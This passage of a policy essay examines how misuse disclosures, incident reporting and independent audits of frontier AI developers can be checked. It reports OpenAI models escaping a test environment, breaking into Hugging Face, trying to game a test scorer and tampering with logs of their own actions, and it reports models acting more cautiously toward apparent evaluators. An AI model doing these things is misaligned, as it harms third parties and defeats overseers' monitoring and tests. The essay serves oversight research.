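Questionnaires make companies easier to compare. The G7 governments started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, and in February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting scheme for it. In the first round, about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, answered a standard questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident management. But they answer in their own words, the OECD doesn't audit the answers, and a company can explain at length how it handles misuse without giving any numbers. A checker can still treat the answers as dated promises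 and compare them with the company's framework and usage policy.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, from training data to the enforcement of usage policies. This third and latest edition covers the companies' flagship models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help them search. Two people scored each item separately and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

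The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the fall comes from a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Fewer companies also cooperated, and those that didn't prepare a report scored about half as much as those that did. But of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse, and some had clearly become less open. For example, OpenAI described for the 2024 edition how its reviewers and automated systems enforced its usage policy, including warnings, suspensions and bans, but its system card for o3 has much less on enforcement.

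Two groups of indicators relate most directly to misuse. The usage-policy indicators cover who may use the model, what they may not do with it, how and how often the company enforces its rules, and whether the rules vary by region. The monitoring indicators cover misuse incidents, security incidents, rewards for finding flaws, a process for reporting flaws, safe harbour for researchers, work with governments and user feedback.

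| Company | Overall score | Usage policy (5 indicators) | Monitoring after release (7 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 80% | 100% |
| Writer | 72 | 80% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 80% | 71% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 100% | 57% |
| Google | 41 | 80% | 43% |
| Amazon | 39 | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 60% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 40% | 29% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 60% | 0% |
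| Mistral | 18 | 60% | 43% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 60% | 0% |
| xAI | 14 | 60% | 0% |
| Average | 41 | 69% | 43% |

Every company earned the two points for stating who may use its model and for what. Meta earned no others in that group, so it disclosed neither how it enforces its rules nor how often. Only Anthropic earned full marks, so it had published some enforcement statistics. The four companies that scored zero for monitoring disclosed nothing adequate about misuse incidents. For most of the others, the group scores don't show which points they earned.

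A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, but not that its disclosures are true or that its safeguards are good. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published any evaluation of how well their safeguards work, and nobody outside the companies could reproduce those evaluations.

The index seems to prompt companies to disclose more. At the end of 2024, Wang and colleagues found no public information about the security of model weights at 11 of 16 companies. A year later, Wan and colleagues gave 8 of the 13 companies they scored the point for disclosing protections against theft, partly because some had published new information in response to the index.

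### Reports on disrupted misuse

OpenAI has published reports on misuse since early 2024. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes two covert influence campaigns, which Antoniuk (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Russian operators ran a sham research institute, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists to place articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

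Readers can check parts of the Russian case because the institute is named and fact-checkers and officials publicly disputed some of the false claims. The Iranian case is harder to check because OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets but didn't name the outlets. In both cases, only OpenAI has the chat logs that connect the campaigns to ChatGPT.

The findings include counts of articles, outlets and fake journalists, but Antoniuk doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI banned or how long it took to detect them. The Iranian articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026. OpenAI took more than a year to stop the operators if they used ChatGPT throughout, or a few weeks if they started using it in September 2026. The Russian operators got round OpenAI's ban on users in Russia with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. This is useful evidence that the ban can fail, but it doesn't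 show how often.

OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish and when. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, published in February 2026, covered several named operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* followed on 10 June and covered two clusters of accounts, probably from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covered one campaign on 25 August, and the report of 8 October covered two. The lower count in August doesn't show that misuse fell that month, because OpenAI selects the cases and the publication dates.

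Anthropic and Google publish similar case studies. In November 2025, Anthropic described a cyber-espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It said that it had detected the campaign in mid-September and that the attackers had about 30 targets. Many such reports give less detail. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of all use of its Gemini model by influence operators. But it didn't give the total, so a reader can't tell whether that means dozens of accounts or thousands.

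Case studies help other platforms recognise the same operators, and they show that a developer catches some misuse. To judge how well it does so, readers would need to know how many requests it screens, how many accounts it bans, how many appeals succeed and how long detection takes. Anthropic publishes some of this information in half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and reinstatements. But readers can't tell from the total how many bans were for serious misuse, such as organised fraud, and how many were for minor violations.

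### Notifying the authorities

Developers must report some incidents to governments. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

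Developers will normally have to report a customer's misuse only if the harm is catastrophic, for example more than 50 deaths. OpenAI would not have had to report either of the October campaigns. The Act also does not require a report when a developer blocks someone trying to build a weapon, although a regulator might learn a lot from such near misses.

New York and Illinois will use similar triggers for incident reports from January 2027, but their ordinary deadline will be 72 hours. California gives developers 15 days from the day they discover the incident.

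The EU sets a much lower threshold, since a single death can count as a serious incident. Signatories of its Code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If a man killed two people with a bomb that a chatbot helped him build, the developer would probably have ten days from learning of its model's role to tell the EU's AI Office, but would not have to report it to California.

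The public will see little of these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and will instead publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information from 2027. EU officials must also protect confidential information. A checker therefore can't compare what a developer told the public with what it told officials. According to Singer and colleagues, California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort and prioritise incident information.

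### How the Hugging Face breach became public

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which nobody had told them to do. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. Although this was not misuse by a customer, the case is a good test of incident reporting because it shows how quickly a developer noticed a serious attack and what it told others. Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

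| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity during a test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have compromised an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
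| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its models were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish full reports |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of understanding what had happened. Counting from 20 July, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July, the EU's five days on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. But OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious until six days after the attack ended, three days after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Reporting deadlines generally start when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer can notice one late and still meet them. OpenAI accepts that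 some early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI's first account gave few details. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but didn't say when. Later reports revealed the date and that staff had dealt with related alerts weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. Five days later, Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted a 23-page report from Hugging Face, the victim, with a short list from OpenAI, the company responsible.

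Outside reviewers then challenged OpenAI's original explanation that the models broke in to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, studied about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hiding a successful cheat is arguably more worrying than looking for answers.

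Even so, OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the June alert or OpenAI's slow response. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report left out the instructions the company had given the agents.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the incident to California. Nobody was hurt, so only the rule on deception seems relevant. The agents tampered with records of their own actions, which could count as deceiving OpenAI to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could argue that the agents targeted a test scorer rather than a safety control, or that the incident didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. California keeps these reports confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI filed one by requesting a copy from the state.

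Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI asked California for monitoring rules. These would address a gap, since a company can report only what it notices. Hugging Face also had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI's account had to be consistent with them. But someone who loses money to a cloned voice usually doesn't know which model produced it, so a developer's account of ordinary misuse often can't be checked against the victim's records.

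### A quarterly misuse report on one page

The OECD has proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents, but social media offers a more developed example. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms report twice a year, in a common template, on what they removed, how many users complained, how often the platform reversed its decision and how accurate its automated tools are. Wan and colleagues drew on such reports when they designed their usage-policy indicators.

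A similar report for AI could fit on one page. The figures below are for an invented developer.

| Item | April to June 2027 |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 billion |
| Conversations the developer caught and confirmed as violations | 240,000 |
| Estimated total of violating conversations, from a random sample of 100,000 | 600,000 (plausible range 370,000 to 930,000) |
| Accounts banned | 35,000: fraud 21,000; sexual images 9,000; cyberattacks 4,000; other 1,000 |
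| Appeals decided, and number that succeeded | 5,000, of which 600 succeeded |
| Time from first known violation to ban | Median 3 days; more than 40 days for the slowest tenth |
| Staged weapons-related attempts caught within 24 hours | 288 of 300 |
| Incidents reported to authorities | 1 |
| Changes to definitions since last quarter | None |

The estimate of 600,000 violations is the most important figure on the page, because a company that published only the 240,000 it caught would look much more successful. The estimate comes from a random sample in which reviewers found 20 violations, or 1 in 5,000 conversations. If they judged correctly, the developer caught about 40 per cent of violations, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to two-thirds.

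Random samples work for fraud but not for very rare misuse. If reviewers found no weapons-related conversations among 100,000, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 90,000 conversations in the quarter. For misuse this rare, the developer has to stage attempts and count how many it catches.

Companies would need to agree on what counts as a violation and whether someone with ten accounts counts once or ten times. They should also publish on a fixed date, perhaps 30 days after the quarter ends, even when the results are embarrassing. An auditor could sample the underlying records and check whether they support the published report.

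### Objections to publishing the numbers

Such a report would probably give attackers little help, because quarterly totals contain no working methods and attackers can already test a filter by trying it. It might still encourage some of them. A criminal who reads that the slowest tenth of bans take more than 40 days may decide that misusing ChatGPT or a rival is worth the risk. Secrecy is easier to justify for weapons, where a low detection rate could attract people who want to build them. A developer could share those results with only a regulator and an auditor until it had fixed the weakness.

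Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because a person or a model has to read the 100,000 sampled conversations, and nearly all of them will be innocent. The developer could remove names, let a model do the first sorting and have a small team read only the doubtful cases. Wan and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing findings from one million consumer conversations, so companies can release combined figures without exposing individual users. Small categories need extra care, because if a company reports two bans for a rare offence in one country, local readers may be able to guess whom it banned.

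Companies also cite trade secrets. Anthropic called information proprietary for 27 of the index's 100 indicators, and Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Misuse statistics reveal far less about how a company builds a model. But the total number of conversations is commercially sensitive, and no company in the index gave detailed figures on how much people used its flagship model. A developer could instead publish misuse rates per million conversations and show the totals only to the auditor.

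The hardest problem is that judging companies by their report counts can reward them for not looking for misuse. In the first half of 2024, OpenAI sent fewer than 1,000 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the US clearing house for such cases. A year later, it sent about 75,000. By then it had more users, had added ways to upload images and had invested in detection. If customers or regulators treated the larger number as a sign of failure, other companies would have a reason to search less carefully.

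Random samples and staged attempts reduce this incentive, because a developer that stops looking for violations will catch a smaller share of them in both. It could still lower its estimate by narrowing its usage policy so that fewer conversations count as violations. Readers would see this in the line on changed definitions, and the developer should then recalculate the previous quarter's estimate under the new policy.

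## Carrying out an independent audit

Somebody still has to check the count in a developer's misuse report against logs that outsiders never see, because the developer did the counting. The same goes for most claims about weapons filters, release decisions and the security of model weights. Auditors have checked company accounts in this way for more than a century, but nobody has settled how to do it for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, is the fullest proposal and borrows from finance, aviation and penetration testing. Applied to misuse, its procedure starts with a contract and ends with an opinion that has an expiry date.

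### What the auditor will judge

The contract sets out the risks, models and period the audit covers, and the documents that supply the criteria. For misuse, those documents would normally be the developer's safety framework, its usage policy and any applicable laws.

An independent audit also needs a defined question for the auditor to answer. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its framework requires. An adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are good enough for the danger. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and deals only with compliance. It avoids the word "audit" because that usually implies a more formal process and a higher level of assurance.

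An auditor can apply a framework's wording directly or first turn it into a list of controls, each of which is either in place or missing. If a framework promises to "restrict access to model weights", the list might require that two people approve each access, that the company retain the access log for a year, and that departing employees lose access within a day. These requirements are much easier to check than the original wording. But whoever writes the list also decides much of the result, so the contract should include the list, dated before any of the findings.

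An audit with a narrow scope can produce an opinion that is accurate but misleading. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. For example, a developer might run a well-guarded chatbot but supply a large customer with a version that has fewer filters. It might also loosen a filter the week after the test. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help if software splits the task into harmless-looking steps. Account checks on the public service won't prevent misuse by thieves who copy the model's weights.

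Under the proposal, auditors would therefore examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its people make decisions. They should also be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

### Four levels of assurance

The contract should state how much confidence readers can place in the auditor's opinion. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence. The costs in the table are their own rough estimates.

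| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor still has to assume | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
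| 3, high | Several years | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring tools work, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

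The levels support different claims about misuse. At level 1, an auditor can report that standard tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 2, the auditor can add that someone else reran the company's own tests and got the same results, and that staff followed the release procedure. Neither level would reliably expose a company that set out to deceive. Level 3 should catch most concealment, and level 4 is meant for cases such as a treaty between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

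When the proposal came out in January 2026, level 1 was the best existing practice, and few outside testers had even that much access. Most could use a model only as an ordinary customer could. They seldom looked at how companies made decisions, and developers often changed a system after the tests without inviting them back. In some other industries, a level 1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. It forecast that level 2 would become feasible by the middle of 2026.

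Levels 3 and 4 are harder because the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing. Someone can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed check is to account for all of the developer's computing power and look for undeclared training. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and its records account for 97 per cent of their use over 90 days. The remaining 3 per cent comes to 270,000 chip-days, enough to run 9,000 chips for a month. That capacity may have been idle, or the developer may have used it to train a model the auditor doesn't know about.

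Continuous monitoring also needs tools that detect changes automatically, and there is no agreement on how large a change must be before an earlier audit opinion stops applying. Secrecy is another obstacle because an auditor who can see everything is a target for thieves. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that lets both sides protect their secrets during a test, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. The proposal gives early 2027 as a possible date for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4, but both dates are uncertain and depend on large investments.

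Homewood and colleagues use a different scale, with three packages for a company's compliance review. In the minimalist package, a large accounting firm reads policies and organisation charts and applies the framework as written, and the company announces only that a review took place. This would tell the public almost nothing, and it falls short of level 1 because the reviewers never examine a model. The comprehensive package adds experts in the relevant dangers, technical evidence, a detailed list of controls and a yearly schedule. The company also publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. These details matter to a client comparing two offers, because both firms could truthfully call their work an independent review.

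### Getting access

A misuse auditor needs at least extensive use of the model, a version with the safeguards removed, and the records behind the developer's claims. The developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, or it could prepare for them next time. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them. The auditor can also plant distinctive markers among the questions, which may later show whether a model was trained on them.

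Developers have good reasons to be careful with auditors. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The usual precautions include having auditors work in reading rooms on company premises, giving them company laptops, logging every file they open, and splitting the most sensitive material among members of the audit team.

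Such precautions can obstruct the audit if every request takes a month, so the contract should set deadlines for answers and name somebody outside the company to settle disputes. If the company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. For example, an auditor who can't see the test logs for a weapons filter shouldn't conclude that the filter probably works.

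### Documents, people and repeated tests

Once auditors have access, they can start with release checklists, risk assessments, incident reports and meeting minutes, which describe what the company intended and what it recorded. Interviews help establish what people did. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no further than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily."

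Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, according to research that Homewood and colleagues cite. But they may also censor themselves. It would help to interview the people who ran a test separately from the executives who relied on it, and to ask both groups what would have stopped the release.

The auditor then repeats a sample of the developer's tests. At level 2, the aim is to confirm that these tests took place as described and that the company didn't report only the favourable results. The auditor also runs new attacks, since the developer has had time to prepare for those on its own list. Writing down the questions, measures and pass marks beforehand prevents both sides from reinterpreting a bad result. The auditor must also check that customers are using the model that was tested, because a perfect score for last month's version may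 be little evidence of how this month's performs.

### Checking eight releases in one year

Suppose a developer released eight models in 2027, and its framework requires the same five steps for each. Eight releases are few enough for the auditor to examine them all instead of sampling. The table shows which records would prove that each step was done and how to check those records against other evidence.

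| Required step | Record that would prove it | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Test the final version for dangerous capabilities | Original logs with dates and the model's digital fingerprint | Compare the fingerprint with the model on the company's servers |
| Decide whether it crosses a threshold | A signed decision with the results attached | Ask the testers which results they had sent by that date |
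| Show that the required safeguards work | The red-team report and the filter settings during the test | Compare the settings with those on release day, and repeat some attacks |
| Approve the release | Minutes, including any objections | Find out from the server logs when customers first had access |
| Publish a system card | The card as it stood on release day | Compare its figures with the original test logs |

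Before opening any of these files, the auditor should check whether there were eight releases. The company's list may leave out a preview for selected customers, or an update that it didn't count as a new model. Google's explanation for Deep Think was that it ran on a model the company had already evaluated, and an auditor would have to verify an answer like that. The same eight releases should appear in the server logs, the invoices and the public list of available models.

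The auditor can work back from a release to check whether the evidence existed when the executives signed, and forward from a worrying test result to find out who heard about it and what they did. An auditor who only works back could miss a warning that never reached the executives. Working forward in an audit of the Hugging Face breach, for example, an auditor could have followed OpenAI's first alert to the on-call staff.

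Suppose the developer passes 38 of the 40 checks. It fails one because it released a model to customers two days before it finished testing the safeguards. It fails the other because the chief risk officer remembers deciding that another model was below the threshold, but nobody can find a signed record of the decision. A compliance rate of 95 per cent would be accurate but not very informative. The auditor should report the early release as a breach, however well the other releases went.

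### Corrections, the opinion and its expiry

Auditors can make mistakes, so the developer should see a draft. The developer might produce the missing decision or show that the Tuesday release went only to its own staff. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct facts and add evidence at set points, with a record of each objection and the auditor's response. A company could use this process to negotiate over the conclusion while claiming to correct facts. Publishing both the original and revised versions is a simple protection. METR (2026) did this after reviewing one of Anthropic's reports, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended that readers use the original.

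The final report needs a scope, a level of assurance, conclusions, the reasoning behind them and recommendations. The company's board should get all of it. The public might get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary is fair. For the invented developer, the opinion could read:

> The company followed its framework for six of its eight releases in 2027. It opened one model to customers two days before it finished testing the safeguards, and it has no record of the threshold decision for another model. We worked at level 2 for four months. We did not examine models used only inside the company, and we express no opinion on whether its thresholds are strict enough. Our conclusions about current safeguards no longer apply if the company materially changes the model, its filters or the rules on who may use it.

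The last sentence matters because AI systems change often. A developer with eight releases a year adds or replaces a model every six or seven weeks on average, so an opinion on current safeguards could be out of date before anyone reads it. The finding about what happened in 2027 remains valid, but a customer deciding whether to buy the product in 2028 can't rely on it alone.

Brundage and colleagues would match the frequency of each check to how quickly its subject changes. An auditor could examine management and security culture once or twice a year, review each major release or serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour for changes. A company that changes a filter would have to tell the auditor, who would then decide whether the audit opinion is still valid.

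### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has come closest to this procedure in a series of published reviews of Anthropic, which cover sabotage by AI models, misalignment and the automation of AI research. None is a misuse audit, but a misuse auditor would face the same problems with access and redaction.

For a pilot on sabotage risk, METR (2025) read Anthropic's drafts in redacted and unredacted form and gathered more evidence in writing and in conversation. Brundage and colleagues count this among the earliest level 1 audits. The reviewers acknowledged that their methods would not have worked if the developer had tried to game the review, which is roughly the limitation expected at that level. For a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again had access to the unredacted text and described what the public version left out.

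The review of May 2026 was more critical. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider couldn't have found that mistake from the published summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that much of the evidence was not public, and that METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

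The terms for publishing audits have varied considerably. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August 2026 report using only Anthropic's internal version, and the company could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. But even an unused veto is bad for readers, because they can't tell whether the company blocked an earlier review.

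METR's work that autumn went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment beyond free use of the models. That is close to level 2 in time and access, although METR was studying only how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

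The resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), gives the main conclusions but omits most of the supporting evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence was redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

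The public version of Anthropic's August report left out the company's doubt about a figure close to a threshold in its own policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes that version, which called the speed-up from AI significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding it seemed plausible. Anthropic also thought its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, so the public sentence was defensible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

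Redactions don't always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators confirmed that they had noted every case in which redacted information was important to their conclusions. A misuse auditor should insist on the right to publish a similar statement, so that readers can see how far they are relying on the auditor's word without any secrets being revealed.

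### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. These evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei admitted a weakness in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

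Anthropic began with METR as an independent evaluator, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

Embedding evaluators within a developer could fix a defect of ordinary audits, which is that an auditor who visits once a year has to reconstruct decisions from the minutes. An embedded evaluator can attend the meetings where those decisions are made. Level 3 requires continuous oversight, and it is hard to see how anyone could provide that from outside.

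Critics worry that evaluators who stay at a company will lose their independence. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators with a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The danger is plausible, and bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, face it too. So far there is little evidence either way. METR's November findings were less flattering to Anthropic than the company's own public account, which counts against capture, but they came from one team in its first months.

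Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The point about authority seems the hardest to answer. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss supervisors whose questions it dislikes. Without legislation, an embedded evaluator's main power is to leave and explain why. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since moved some way towards his critics by proposing that legislation cover both audits and embedded evaluators.

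The other dispute is over redaction. Anthropic kept the right to remove material that is proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei replies that Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redactions to be a political and commercial matter.

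Amodei's rule has worked in one respect. METR published an unwelcome finding in November, and Anthropic removed evidence for the conclusion but left the conclusion in. But the rule depends on the company's motive, which outsiders can't observe, and a damaging fact about misuse will often be commercially sensitive as well. If a test showed that a simple trick defeats a weapons filter, Anthropic would be right to hide the trick for security, but it would also have a bad commercial reason to hide the failure. A workable rule would let it redact the method but not the failure rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes, so that the company isn't the only judge of its own redactions.

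### Models that adapt to the person asking

Even an auditor with full access may get unrepresentative answers from the model. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Its researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's identity. Krywko reports that answers to employees of AI labs tended to be more cautious, with longer and more critical reasoning.

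The effects were small on average, so they don't invalidate every earlier test. But they are a problem for a misuse audit, because extra caution makes the safeguards look better than they are. An embedded evaluator who uses a company laptop and staff account may look just like an employee to the model.

Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't know how to solve the problem. Reading the transcripts therefore protects an audit less than it used to.

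Auditors could at least measure the effect by sending the same harmful requests from a staff account, an ordinary paid account and an account with the history of a typical small business, then reporting the refusal rates separately. If the model refuses 98 per cent of requests from staff and 93 per cent from the small business, criminals will face a rate nearer the lower figure. Chiodo would go further and sample the model's behaviour where nothing signals that it is being observed, for instance in real conversations. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past use don't help to anticipate new problems. Auditors need both real traffic, to see how the safeguards behave today, and staged attacks, to test for misuse that nobody has tried yet.

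### What companies did with earlier findings

An audit improves safety only if the company acts on it, and the public record on that is poor. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, draws 1,120 findings from 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026. Of these findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a problem that could pose a credible hazard by the standards of the companies' own frameworks.

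They then looked for responses. For 154 of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk (86 per cent), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. To count, the company had to describe a measure, such as a model change, new safeguard or access restriction, and attribute it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

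The study measures whether outsiders can tell that a company responded to a warning, and mostly they can't. The 86 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that companies ignored all those warnings. A developer may repair a flaw quietly, or include the repair in its next model without crediting anyone, and few companies have promised to publish such responses. After the study's cutoff, OpenAI made a traceable repair in response to SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, which shows that such responses are possible.

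An auditor can write a contract that requires the company to answer every finding within a set period, such as 30 days, with either a dated repair or a reason for doing nothing. The auditor would then repeat the test and publish the outcome. Belfer Center researchers recommend formal arrangements of this kind after comparing AI with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### Auditing an empty framework

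This effort may be wasted if the framework requires nothing. Suppose a developer promises to apply safeguards "as appropriate", and the auditor finds a signed memo for each of its eight releases concluding that the existing safeguards were appropriate. The developer has complied, but when its customers read that an independent auditor has confirmed this, many will assume that somebody checked whether the model is safe. Financial auditors have long struggled with this gap between what the public expects of an audit and what it covers. Here the audit could do harm, because the auditor's reputation would make an empty promise more credible.

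The objection is correct as a criticism of compliance opinions. A level 4 audit of that clause would establish no more than a level 1 audit could, so an auditor should narrow the work or turn it down, as an accountant would.

But besides promises, an auditor can check developers' factual claims, for example that a filter blocks 99 per cent of a certain kind of request or that outside experts tested a model for three weeks. Whether these are true doesn't depend on what the framework requires. METR also needed no pass mark in May, when it reviewed the evidence for Anthropic's claim that a risk was very low and found the evidence too weak. The same method would work on a developer's claim that its safeguards against biological misuse are sufficient.

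An auditor can also use outside criteria. Brundage and colleagues want audits to compare what each company does with regulations and industry best practice, as well as with each company's own policies. But they concede that existing regulations contain few substantive standards, so an auditor may find that a company does less than its competitors and still be unable to say whether any of them does enough.

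More likely, only some of a framework's clauses will be too vague to test, and then the wording of the auditor's opinion matters a great deal. Suppose a framework has 40 clauses, of which 15 are precise enough to test, and the company kept all 15. It would be misleading to write that "the company complied with its framework." The auditor should write that the company complied with 15 clauses and that the other 25 can't be tested, and list those 25. A customer could then ask the company to rewrite the ones that matter before paying for another audit.

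## Keeping auditors independent and competent

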